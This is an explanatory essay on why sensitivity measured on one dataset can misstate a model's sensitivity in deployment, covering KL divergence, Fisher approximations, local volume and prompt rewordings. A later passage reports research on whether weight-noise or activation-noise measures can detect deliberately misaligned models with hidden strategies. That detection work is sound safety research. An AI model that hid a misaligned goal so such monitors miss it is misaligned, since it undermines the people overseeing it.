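# Using a single evaluation dataset to approximate a model's sensitivity across all deployment inputs

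## What one dataset is asked to stand in for

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and returns an output, usually a probability for each possible answer or next word. Numbers inside the model, called parameters, determine its output for each input. The model's sensitivity is how much its output changes when the parameters or the input change slightly. Engineers want to know it before they shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware or release it to people who will phrase the same request in many ways.

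Researchers usually want a model's average sensitivity over all the inputs it will meet in use, but they compute the average over one dataset. The two averages sometimes agree closely, but they can also differ by a factor of three or more, and the computed one looks equally credible either way.

### The target and the estimate

Let s(x) be the model's sensitivity on a single input x, meaning how much its output on x changes under a specified small change. A value of s(x) means nothing until we specify what changes, by how much, and how to measure the effect on the output.

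For models that output probabilities, a common yardstick is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model gives each possible output y the probability p(y), and the altered model gives it p′(y), then

KL = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p′(y) ).

The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the altered model assigns less probability to outputs that were likely under the original. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers and the original model gives the first a probability of 90%. An alteration that lowers this to 85% produces a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Lowering it to 78% produces 0.05 nats, and lowering it to 38% produces about 0.6.

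The small change can be made to the parameters, through fine-tuning (further training), pruning (deleting some parameters), quantization (storing them at lower precision) or random noise. In *REAL-Q*, a method for quantizing language models, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) take s(x) to be the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and the lower-precision model on x, and average it over a small calibration set. They prefer KL to perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts a given text, because KL reflects the shift in the whole output distribution and tracks changes in behaviour more faithfully. *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (2026) compares the model's output when a small random vector is added to the original values of chosen parameters with its output when the same vector is subtracted from them. It divides the difference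 by twice the step size, squares the result, and averages over many random vectors to get s(x). For very small parameter changes, the Fisher information, a matrix explained in the next section, gives a quick approximation to the KL divergence.

The small change can also be made to the input, such as a rewording or some noise in the pixels. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines s(x) as the average divergence between the output on x and the outputs on nearby versions of x that keep its meaning. The worst case over those versions is an upper limit on this average. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, built one measure for both input changes and parameter changes, but low sensitivity to one doesn't imply low sensitivity to the other. A model can give the same answers after its parameters are rounded and still give different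 answers to two phrasings of one question.

Now let P be the deployment distribution: the inputs that the model will meet in use, each as often as it will occur. The target is the expected sensitivity under P,

E_P[s(x)] = Σ P(x) · s(x).

The estimate is the plain average over the n examples x_1, …, x_n in the dataset,

(1/n) Σ s(x_i).

As n grows, the estimate converges to E_Q[s(x)], where Q is the distribution from which the evaluation dataset was effectively drawn. This need not equal E_P[s(x)], the average over deployment inputs. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark and its accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions, which need different error bars. But "similar questions" still means questions like those in the benchmark, so even the wider figure concerns Q, and applying it to P requires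 a further argument.

### Why people make do with one dataset

Evaluations rely on one dataset partly because measuring sensitivity takes many model runs and realistic inputs are hard to collect. Every example needs at least two runs, one before the change and one after, and noise measurements need many more. In its main experiment on photographs, *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* uses 32 random directions per image, each with a plus and a minus sign, so one value of s(x) takes 64 runs. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) shows the difficulty of collecting realistic inputs. It studies a chatbot that answers students' administrative questions at a Warsaw university faculty. A Google tool generated 1,851 test questions from the faculty's documents at almost no cost, while a survey of students yielded 322 questions from 89 people.

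Privacy is another reason. Companies that hold real conversations often can't share them with whoever runs the measurement, or can share them only after altering them. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, bases 65 of its 100 queries on patterns from real users in a closed trial, rewritten to protect those users' privacy. This seems a sensible compromise, but rewriting changes the wording, which is a problem for anyone studying a model's sensitivity to wording.

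Some of the deployment inputs don't exist yet. There are no usage logs before launch, and later logs cover only past inputs, while the target concerns future ones. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated examples and used each model's score from one year to predict its score in a later year. The errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight. The direction of drift also varied by task. The two GPT-5.6 models they tested did better on more recent news questions but worse on more recent citation-prediction tasks. These results measure accuracy, so they apply to sensitivity only by analogy, on the grounds that both are averages over inputs and change when the inputs change.

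So people use readily available data. According to *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025), the calibration set for compressing general-purpose language models is generally a sample of pretraining text, such as WikiText (Wikipedia articles) or C4 (scraped web pages). WikiText differs from most chatbot input, since few users type encyclopedia paragraphs.

### Three sources of error

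The dataset may have too few examples. An average over 50 inputs varies more from sample to sample than one over 5,000. With n independent examples, this sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It is the only error that a standard confidence interval accounts for.

Drawing the dataset from Q instead of P introduces an error equal to the gap between E_Q[s(x)] and E_P[s(x)], and adding more examples from Q does not reduce it. The milder form of this error is covariate shift, where P and Q differ in how often inputs occur but the quantity measured on each input stays the same. Sensitivity fits that description well because, once the model and the perturbation are fixed, s(x) depends only on x, as long as x means the entire input, including any hidden instructions and earlier conversation. The severe form is a failure of coverage, where some kind of input occurs in deployment but never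 in the dataset.

For the Warsaw chatbot, questions about class schedules made up 8.3% of the generated set and 27.0% of the students' questions. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions, but the generated set had none. To check whether the unequal sizes of the two sets could explain the difference, Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions. On a scale from 0 to 1 bit, the topic mix of these subsets differed from that of the full generated set by 0.016 on average, while that of the students' questions differed from it by 0.203. The best-scoring search configuration found the right source page among its top five results for about 90% of questions in the generated subsets and 53% of the students' questions.

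The second percentage, the "authentic" score, covers only the 165 student questions that had a single source page to find, which leaves out nearly half of what students asked. The drop also persisted when the comparison accounted for topic. Student questions averaged 6.8 words and generated ones 15.7, so two questions under one topic label can still be quite different inputs. Anyone who sorts inputs into categories has to make them fine enough that, within each category, s has the same average in the dataset and in deployment.

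Rerunning the same examples doesn't make up for missing coverage either. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place a benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale and look for the widest gap. They prove that an improvement confined to a range of difficulty no wider than that gap can go entirely undetected, however many times each question is repeated.

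Even if the dataset represents deployment inputs perfectly, the sensitivity measure s may miss the behaviour of interest. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that perturbed the layers of LLaMA-3-8B and ranked them by how much perplexity suffered, then by how much mathematical performance suffered. The correlation between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.08. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.02. An engineer who protected the layers that mattered most for perplexity would have preserved mathematical performance roughly as well as one who chose layers at random.

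*When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves the same point for quantization methods that choose the compressed parameters by minimizing a stand-in loss on calibration data. If the parameters that minimize the true average of the stand-in loss are worse on the loss that matters, more calibration data cannot help. This can happen even when the final evaluation uses the calibration distribution, so the problem is separate from any mismatch between P and Q.

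Large samples can make the last two errors more misleading, because the interval around the estimate narrows while the estimate stays off target. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between model answers. The usual 95% intervals ignore the choice of judge model and the phrasing of its prompt, and they contained the true value less often as the sample grew. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives closely parallel requirements for safety tests: enough samples, inputs that represent deployment, and results that hold beyond the particular test items.

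### A running example

Suppose a model receives three kinds of input, A, B and C, and someone perturbs the model in one fixed way, such as by replacing it with a particular lower-precision version. Later sections return to this invented example.

| Kind | Mean s (nats) | Share of dataset | Share of deployment | Part of dataset average | Part of deployment average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 80% | 50% | 0.008 | 0.005 |
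| B | 0.05 | 18% | 40% | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.60 | 2% | 10% | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | **0.029** | **0.085** |

The dataset average is 0.029 nats and the deployment average is 0.085, so the dataset understates the model's sensitivity about threefold. Kind C accounts for 0.048 of the 0.056 gap. Inputs of this kind are rare in both places, but they are five times as common in deployment, and the model is especially sensitive on them.

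The average over ten thousand examples from this dataset would be 0.029 plus or minus about 0.002 (counting only the variation between kinds), and that whole interval is far below the true figure. If the dataset had no C, with A and B in the same proportion as before, the average would fall to 0.017, a fifth of the true figure.

### How large the gap can be

The size of the gap has a limit, and the derivation takes a few lines. Start from the definition:

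E_P[s] − E_Q[s] = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · s(x).

Write m for the dataset-side average E_Q[s]. Subtracting m from every s(x) changes nothing, because P and Q each sum to one and the constant cancels. Then take out a factor of Q(x):

E_P[s] − E_Q[s] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x) − 1) · (s(x) − m).

The right-hand side is now an average under Q of a product. The first factor is how over- or under-represented x is in deployment (the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight, which the section on reweighting puts to use). The second is how unusual its sensitivity is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of a product can't exceed the square root of the two factors' mean squares multiplied together. The mean square of the second factor is the variance of s under Q. The mean square of the first has a name of its own, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

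χ²(P,Q) = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)² = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

Hence

|E_P[s] − E_Q[s]| ≤ √( χ²(P,Q) · Var_Q(s) ).

Statisticians call this the Chapman–Robbins inequality. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016) gives it with the letters P and Q swapped.

In the example, A, B and C contribute 0.1125, 0.269 and 0.320 to χ², for a total of 0.70. The variance of s under Q, counting only variation between kinds, is 0.0069. The bound is then √(0.70 × 0.0069), or about 0.070, compared with a true gap of 0.056. We can leave out variation within kinds here because P and Q differ only in the shares of the kinds and the gap depends only on the kind averages.

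That is close for a general-purpose inequality. A better-known one, which Katsoulakis and colleagues also list, uses the KL divergence between P and Q and the largest value that s can take. With a KL divergence of 0.245 nats and a largest kind average of 0.60, it allows a gap of 0.42, which is too large to be useful. The χ² version is tighter because it depends on how much s varies under Q, not on the maximum of s. It also can't be improved in general. *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023) gives a form of χ² that implies that, for any P and Q, some function s comes arbitrarily close to the limit.

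The bound has requirements that may be hard to meet. It depends on P, or at least the deployment share of each kind of input, and on the variance of s under Q, which a small dataset with few or no examples of C will underestimate. Q must also give nonzero probability to every input that occurs in deployment. If P(x) > 0 and Q(x) = 0 for some x, the χ² divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

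Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in score between two models that holds even when the benchmark has gaps in coverage. The bound multiplies the steepest rate at which that difference changes along the difficulty scale by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the benchmark's questions along that scale to match the target. It assumes smoothness, meaning that questions of similar difficulty give similar values. I think that assumption is hard to defend for a sensitivity that jumps from 0.05 to 0.60 between one kind of input and the next.

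Because the χ² bound is a product, it is small when either factor is small. Given a sound measure and enough examples, one dataset is therefore enough if s hardly varies across inputs or if P is close to Q. With the same mismatched shares but sensitivities of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 for the three kinds, the dataset average is 0.042 and the deployment average is 0.046, a difference that would change few decisions. With the original sensitivities and deployment shares of 78, 19 and 3%, which most people would call a close match to the dataset's 80, 18 and 2%, the deployment average is 0.035, still about a fifth above the dataset's 0.029. Nearly all of that increase comes from one extra percentage point of C, so P and Q have to be close on the rare inputs where the model is fragile.

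P and Q can also differ a good deal in ways that happen to be unrelated to s, in which case the differences cancel. They don't cancel in the running example, where the correlation under Q between the importance weight and the sensitivity is 0.81.

The limited evidence available suggests that s often varies a great deal. Shu and Zhu measured how sensitive an image classifier, ResNet50, was to tiny changes in each picture of a standard collection, CIFAR10. Among the test pictures, the value at the 99th percentile was about 39 times the value at the 75th. Sensitivity also differed between the test and training pictures, with 95th-percentile values of 0.678 and 0.064 respectively. ResNet50 is older and much smaller than today's language models, and the measure isn't KL divergence. But a tenfold difference within one collection suggests that calibration sets drawn from pretraining text may misrepresent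 sensitivity in deployment, so anyone using one mainly needs to show that P is close to Q.

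## Measuring sensitivity to parameter changes on a dataset

### Changing the weights and comparing the outputs

The most direct way to measure sensitivity to a parameter change is to make the change, run the original and altered models on every input in the dataset, and average the KL divergence between their outputs. One altered model is enough for a specific change, such as rounding the parameters to four bits. If the change is random noise, the average should also cover several noise vectors.

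This method needs no correct answers, because it only compares the model's outputs before and after the change, and it works for changes of any size. A language model gives a distribution for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in a text, so each position counts as an input, with all the preceding text as x. A plain average over positions gives a 2,000-token text ten times the weight of a 200-token text. Weighting every text equally requires averaging within each text first. The two averages correspond to different distributions Q, even though they use the same dataset.

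### The Fisher approximation

The direct method has to start again for each new change. For small changes, the Fisher information predicts the result for all of them at once. Let θ be the list of parameters and δ the list of changes to them. The KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum, where the slope vanishes. The first term that survives in a Taylor expansion is therefore the quadratic one. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives it as

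KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

with an error of third order in δ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for each parameter. To this order it makes no difference which of the two models comes first in the KL divergence.

Written out, δᵀFδ is the sum of F_ij δ_i δ_j over all pairs of parameters. Suppose each δ_i is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². Then δ_i δ_j averages to zero when i and j differ, and to σ² when they are the same. The off-diagonal terms drop out, which leaves

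average KL ≈ ½ σ² tr F,

where tr F, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The saving is enormous. For a model with 7 billion parameters, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, but its diagonal has only 7 billion. For a fixed change such as rounding, the off-diagonal terms don't drop out, and anyone who uses the diagonal alone is assuming that the effects of rounding different weights neither reinforce nor cancel each other.

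The entries of F come from gradients. The gradient ∇log p(y|x) lists how fast the log-probability of output y changes as each parameter changes. The Fisher information averages the products of its entries twice:

F = E_x [ E_y [ ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ] ].

The inner average is over possible outputs y, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and the outer average is over inputs x. As Martens notes, the real input distribution is often unavailable, so people use a sample of inputs instead. The choice of sample affects only the outer average, because for a given x, the inner average depends only on the model.

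If F(x) is the inner average for one input, the sensitivity on that input is s(x) = ½σ² tr F(x). Averaging s(x) over a dataset estimates E_Q[s(x)], as the direct method does, and the estimate can differ from E_P[s(x)] for the same reasons.

A model with one parameter shows the arithmetic. Let it give answer 1 the probability p = sigmoid(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and answer 0 the rest. Set θ = 1 and let the dataset contain the inputs 0, 1 and 4. The gradient of the log-probability is (1−p)x for answer 1 and −px for answer 0. Squaring each and weighting by the model's own probabilities gives

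F(x) = p·(1−p)²x² + (1−p)·p²x² = p(1−p)x².

This is 0 for input 0, 0.197 for input 1 and 0.283 for input 4, so the true Fisher averages 0.160. The model multiplies θ by the input, so when the input is 0, no change in θ can alter the output. (A later section covers weights that a whole dataset never uses.) The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If inputs 0, 1 and 4 made up 80%, 10% and 10% of the data, it would be 0.048. If they made up 10%, 10% and 80%, it would be 0.246 for the same model, about five times as high.

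In this example, the quadratic approximation is much less accurate for large changes than for small ones. For a change of 0.1 in θ, it predicts a KL divergence of 0.00080, while the direct method gives 0.00074 when θ rises and 0.00087 when it falls. For a change of 1, the approximation predicts 0.080 in both directions, while the direct method gives 0.046 when θ rises and 0.238 when it falls. Coarse rounding or heavy pruning may well change the parameters too much for the approximation to hold, so the direct method is worth running at the size of change that matters.

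We can also use the approximation in reverse to estimate tr F without gradients, by adding small noise, measuring the average KL divergence and dividing it by ½σ². Averaging the results for +0.1 and −0.1 above gives 0.161, close to the exact value of 0.160. Large models need few noise vectors. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that the variance of the curvature measured along a random direction in n dimensions is 2/(n+2) times the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. If n is 31 million and the eigenvalues' standard deviation equals their mean, one random direction typically gives the average curvature to within 0.03%. Even if the standard deviation were a hundred times the mean, the error would be about 2.5%. So when estimating average sensitivity to small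 noise, it is usually better to use computing time on extra inputs than on extra noise vectors.

### The empirical Fisher

Computing the inner average exactly requires a gradient for every possible output, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. A popular shortcut, the empirical Fisher, computes one gradient per input, using the answer recorded in the dataset (the label), and squares it. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, defends this as a logical choice because the correct label matters most for the loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

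In the one-parameter example, suppose that all three labels are 1.

| Input | Probability of answer 1 | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.283 | 0.005 |
| Average | | **0.160** | **0.026** |

The empirical Fisher is about a sixth of the true one, and it puts inputs 1 and 4 in the opposite order. On input 4 the model is already 98.2% sure of the correct answer, so a small change in θ hardly affects that answer's log-probability, and the gradient is small. The true Fisher also counts answer 0. The model gives that answer a probability of only 1.8%, but its squared gradient is 15.4, so it contributes 0.278 of the input's total of 0.283. The empirical Fisher therefore greatly understates the model's sensitivity on inputs it answers correctly and confidently.

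The shortcut also makes the result depend on the labels. If someone had mislabelled input 4 as 0, the empirical average would rise from 0.026 to 5.17, while the true Fisher would stay at 0.160. Reweighting the inputs to match deployment can correct the effect of the dataset's inputs on the empirical Fisher, but not the effect of its labels. Deployment inputs often have no labels, so it isn't clear what deployment average the empirical Fisher is supposed to estimate.

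Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn against this shortcut in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, the standard reference on the problem, though they credit Martens, and Pascanu and Bengio, with raising it earlier. The paper is about training methods that use the Fisher information to choose each step, but its argument also applies to sensitivity. Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample-based estimate of the Fisher information, because its labels come from the data and not from the model's own distribution. The term is also confusing because some statisticians use it for the true Fisher averaged over a sample of inputs, which is what one would want from a dataset.

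The usual defence is that the two matrices agree when the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues show that this requires a model that can reproduce the true label probabilities, and enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find the parameters that do so. In the example, input 4 would need to have the label 0 in 1.8% of cases, which would make its empirical average 0.283.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher is a good approximation. In one experiment, it was a poor approximation for the models that were wrong about the shape of the data, which classified at least 85% of examples correctly, but not for the model that was right about it, which classified 73% correctly. Very flexible networks have a different problem, because they can fit their training examples almost perfectly. This drives each example's gradient, and therefore the empirical Fisher,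 towards zero, even though the model may still be quite sensitive to changes in its weights.

A language model may come closer to meeting the required condition when tested on ordinary text it has not memorized, since many continuations are plausible and the model's probabilities may roughly match how often each one occurs. I expect the condition to fail more badly on a benchmark of questions that the model answers correctly with near certainty.

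Martens points out that the empirical Fisher's rank is at most the number of examples. With a calibration set of 500 labelled examples, it can therefore capture sensitivity along at most 500 independent directions in a parameter space with perhaps billions of dimensions. The true Fisher's limit is higher because each input contributes gradients for many possible outputs.

The remedy is to draw one answer for each input from the model's own probabilities and use its gradient in place of the label's. This still takes one gradient per input, so it adds almost no computation. The result is right on average but noisy. On input 4 of the example, 98.2% of draws would give 0.005 and the remaining 1.8% would give 15.4, so the mean is 0.283 but the standard deviation is about 2.

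Despite the warning, recent work relies on labels. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) scores each parameter by its average squared gradient on a calibration set of recorded responses, and notes that this is not exactly the model's own Fisher information. *Less is MoE* (2026) uses the same kind of score to choose which experts (specialized parts of a language model) to remove. It also interprets the score more modestly, as a measure of how much the loss on the recorded answer varies, to first order, when a parameter changes.

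On that reading, the empirical Fisher measures sensitivity as the mean squared change in the log-probability of the recorded answer. An engineer who cares only about those answers could reasonably want it. But this measure leaves out changes among the other possible outputs, which the KL divergence includes, and multiplying it by ½σ² doesn't give an expected KL divergence in nats.

### What the shortcuts cost in practice

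van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the Fisher information. The setting was elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network new tasks without letting it forget old ones. While the network learns a new task, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σ F_ii (θ_i − θ̂_i)²,

where θ̂_i is the parameter's value after the old tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, this is ½δᵀFδ with only the diagonal of F, so the method penalizes the predicted change in the network's outputs on the old tasks. If the Fisher values misjudge which weights matter, the network protects the wrong ones and forgets more.

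Split CIFAR-10, the harder of the two tests, divides a standard collection of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. Van de Ven ran every variant 30 times with different random seeds and reported each variant's results at its best value of λ.

| How the Fisher was computed | Final accuracy (%) | Standard error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, every class (exact) | 84.91 | 0.65 | 972 |
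| 500 examples, every class (exact) | 84.57 | 0.72 | 668 |
| All examples, one class drawn from the model | 83.77 | 0.72 | 817 |
| All examples, recorded label (empirical) | 83.28 | 0.77 | 817 |
| All examples, recorded labels, gradients summed in batches of 128 | 83.38 | 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 | 1.34 | 627 |

The batched version contains a further error, which probably arose from the way the programming library PyTorch handles gradients. Computing the Fisher information requires squaring each example's gradient and then adding the squares. PyTorch's batch operations return only the summed gradient of a batch, and several implementations square that sum instead. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, the squares add up to 18, but the square of the sum is zero, so a parameter that strongly affects both examples appears to have no effect. According to van de Ven, two widely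 used continual-learning libraries square the summed gradient, which probably makes this the most common version in that field.

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fishers for Free?* that summing gradients across examples before squaring still gives an unbiased estimate, once scaled for batch size, if the labels are sampled from the model. Under the model's own distribution, each example's gradient averages to zero, so the products of different examples' gradients do too. This is not guaranteed for the labels recorded in the dataset.

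Computing the inner average exactly on 500 examples did better than using shortcuts on the full dataset, because leaving out examples adds only sampling error to the outer average (a later section covers how many examples are enough). Using the recorded label changes the inner average itself, and adding examples doesn't remove that error. Drawing one class from the model is unbiased but adds noise, because the draw will usually miss the improbable classes whose gradients are large. With two classes per task, the exact inner average needs only two gradients per image. Computing it on 500 images added 41 seconds to the time needed to train without a penalty, while the empirical Fisher on all images added 190 seconds. Van de Ven advises anyone short of computing time to reduce the number of examples first.

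The advice makes sense, but the accuracy figures support it only weakly. The exact version beat the empirical one by 1.63 points. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.0, so chance could account for it. The 500-example version's lead is smaller, at 1.29 points. The benefit of using a penalty at all is much clearer, since even the crudest version of the Fisher beat no penalty by almost 14 points. On the easier test, with handwritten digits, all five versions scored between 98.9 and 99.1%, against 85.4% without a penalty.

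Accuracy at the best λ also doesn't show how much the Fisher estimates differ in scale, which matters more here. Tuning λ compensates for an estimate that is far too small or too large, as long as it gives the parameters roughly the right relative importance. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did.

Li and colleagues got similar results with a substitute that takes even less computation. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients, and they used this in place of the empirical Fisher in six settings, including pruning and model merging. It performed about as well and loaded in under a second, whereas computing the Fisher for one of the merging experiments took about eight hours. But in a continual-learning test on another collection of photographs, the substitute scored 61.5% without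 rescaling and 75.3% with it, compared with 76.0% for the empirical Fisher. They didn't test against the true Fisher, so the results don't show how much using the dataset's labels reduces accuracy.

These shortcuts are therefore reasonable for ranking parameters, which is all that pruning needs. But expected sensitivity is measured in nats, with no λ to compensate for an error of scale, so estimating it requires the true Fisher or the direct method.

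van de Ven's tests also leave the outer average almost untouched. The networks' training and test images come from the same collections, so P and Q match closely, and the experiment compares only ways of computing F once someone has supplied suitable inputs.

### Local volume

All the methods so far fix the size of the parameter change and measure its effect on the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose instead fix how much the outputs may change and measure the size of the region in which the weights can vary. This region contains every setting of the weights reachable from the trained model in a straight line while the average KL divergence stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. Its size is called the local volume. In most of their work, they measure it as the probability that weights drawn at random from the network's initialization distribution fall inside the region.

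The estimate of this probability for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. A larger local volume means the model tolerates larger changes to its weights.

To estimate it, they move away from the trained weights in a random direction and find the distance at which the average KL divergence reaches the cutoff. They then add up the probability along that line, counting distant points more because there is more space further out, and average the results over typically 100 directions. Using a probability keeps the result finite even if the KL divergence never reaches the cutoff in some direction.

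Local volume has a simple connection to the Fisher information. For a small cutoff ε, the quadratic approximation gives the distance to the edge in a direction u (a vector of length one) as

r = √( 2ε / uᵀFu ).

The region is then an ellipsoid whose ordinary volume is proportional to ε^(n/2) / √(det F), where n is the number of parameters and det F is the product of F's eigenvalues. On Pythia, the estimates grew with the cutoff at roughly this rate. Halving any eigenvalue enlarges the volume by the same factor, however small the eigenvalue is. Average sensitivity to noise depends instead on the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the most sensitive directions dominate it. Two models can therefore have the same average sensitivity to noise and very different local volumes.

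The product also makes local volume much harder to estimate. In the earlier calculation, random directions in a 31-million-parameter model gave curvatures that differed by only about 0.03%. But the volume depends on r raised to the power n, and at that power this difference becomes a factor of around 10^1,700. A few rare, long directions account for most of the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose say the basic estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling more often along directions that appear flat from gradient information, then correcting for the uneven sampling. A large overestimate is extremely unlikely, so they treat higher estimates as more accurate, but they still don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

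The choice of dataset introduces another error. Scherlis and Belrose first describe a region where the KL divergence is low "across all inputs", but their formal definition uses an average over inputs drawn from a dataset. For Pythia, that dataset was 20 text sequences, or 10,926 tokens, from a large text collection called the Pile. A change to the weights that made the model worse at French but didn't affect its predictions on those 20 sequences would count as inside the region.

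Requiring the cutoff to hold for every possible input could only shrink the region, because any weights that passed that test would also pass the average over 20 sequences. So relative to the "all inputs" description, using the dataset makes the volume too large, while the sampling problem makes the estimate too small. Nothing suggests that the two errors are similar in size, so one can't rely on them to cancel.

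Even so, a measurement on one dataset has reflected a model's behaviour on other data. Scherlis and Belrose trained a ConvNeXt image classifier normally, then trained a "poisoned" version with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still learned its ordinary training images, but it generalized worse. Disturbing the weights showed that its local volume was smaller, both on 1,024 held-out images and on the ordinary training images, where the two networks' outputs were too similar to tell them apart.

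This result is encouraging for anyone with a single dataset, but it comes from one architecture and one artificial kind of damage. The difference also depended on the stage of training. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the run, and its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on held-out images began to diverge strongly.

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, later measured local volume in small, randomly initialized networks and in networks learning modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock). Volume generally fell during training, but it did not predict how well different designs would learn. Networks with two different activation functions, the simple operations applied inside each layer, had similar volumes, yet more of one kind than the other learned to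 generalize. The group also found no significant difference between using uniformly distributed inputs and using inputs based on the training data. This is a rare direct test of the outer average, and the result is favourable, but such small networks and simple tasks provide little evidence about a chatbot.

In a second follow-up, EleutherAI tested whether local volume could detect misaligned models, which had been deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals. A model with a hidden strategy, they reasoned, might be more fragile. An earlier method had succeeded by adding noise to the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes while processing an input. EleutherAI reproduced that result, finding that the misaligned models' outputs changed more under strong noise. Adding noise to the weights did not separate the misaligned models from the others. The misaligned models changed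 slightly less on average, and restricting the noise to the layer that had worked for activations did not help.

The group then computed a local volume for each input to see whether it could identify anomalous ones. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating inputs with small volumes as anomalous scored 0.380, worse than guessing, and reversing the rule would raise the score to only 0.620. They also measured how far the weights could move in each of a fixed set of directions, and flagged inputs with unusual patterns of distances. This method scored 0.572, while the best method based on activations scored 0.762.

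These failures don't undermine the average KL divergence as a measure of how much a model's outputs change when its weights do, but they count against inferring more from it. An input can be unusually sensitive to weight noise without being unusual in other ways, and a model robust to weight noise on a dataset may still have been trained to misbehave. EleutherAI dropped this line of research and turned to how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, partly on the grounds that people can read the data, whereas individual parameters have no clear meaning.

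## Measuring sensitivity to input changes on a dataset

Anyone who can prompt a model can measure its sensitivity to input changes, even without access to its weights, by comparing its outputs for an input and an altered version of that input. The result depends as much on which alterations they try as on which dataset they use.

### The average over changes

Let Π(x′|x) be the probability of picking x′ as the altered version of x. In symbols, the average divergence that the first section took from *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* is

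s(x) = Σ Π(x′|x) · D( p(·|x), p(·|x′) ),

where p(·|x) is the model's output distribution on x and D is a divergence such as KL. The full measurement is therefore an average over changes inside an average over inputs.

For a language model, the altered versions are usually rewordings of a prompt. They have to preserve its meaning, or a model that correctly gives different answers to different questions will look unstable. They should also resemble the rewordings that users produce. This is harder because nobody knows in advance how people will phrase their requests, whereas an engineer who rounds a model's weights knows exactly how the weights will change. The paper's default mix is 50% paraphrases, 30% small edits such as synonyms and altered punctuation, and 20% disruptive changes found by search. That mix may suit training, but there is no reason to expect real users' rewordings to match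 it. So s(x) can be wrong for deployment even if every x in the dataset is a real user's prompt.

### Average and worst case

A stricter measure uses the largest divergence that any permitted change produces, instead of the average over all changes. The two measures can rank models differently. For example, across ten equally common rewordings of one prompt, a model that diverges sharply on one rewording and barely on the rest can have a lower average but a higher maximum than a model that diverges moderately on all ten.

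| | KL on nine rewordings (nats) | KL on the tenth | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| Model N | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.039 | 0.30 |

N is less sensitive than M on average but more sensitive in the worst case. The average is the better guide to ordinary use, but the worst case matters more if someone may be searching for a phrasing that breaks the model. N would also be more sensitive on average if people used the tenth wording more than about 14% of the time, instead of 10%.

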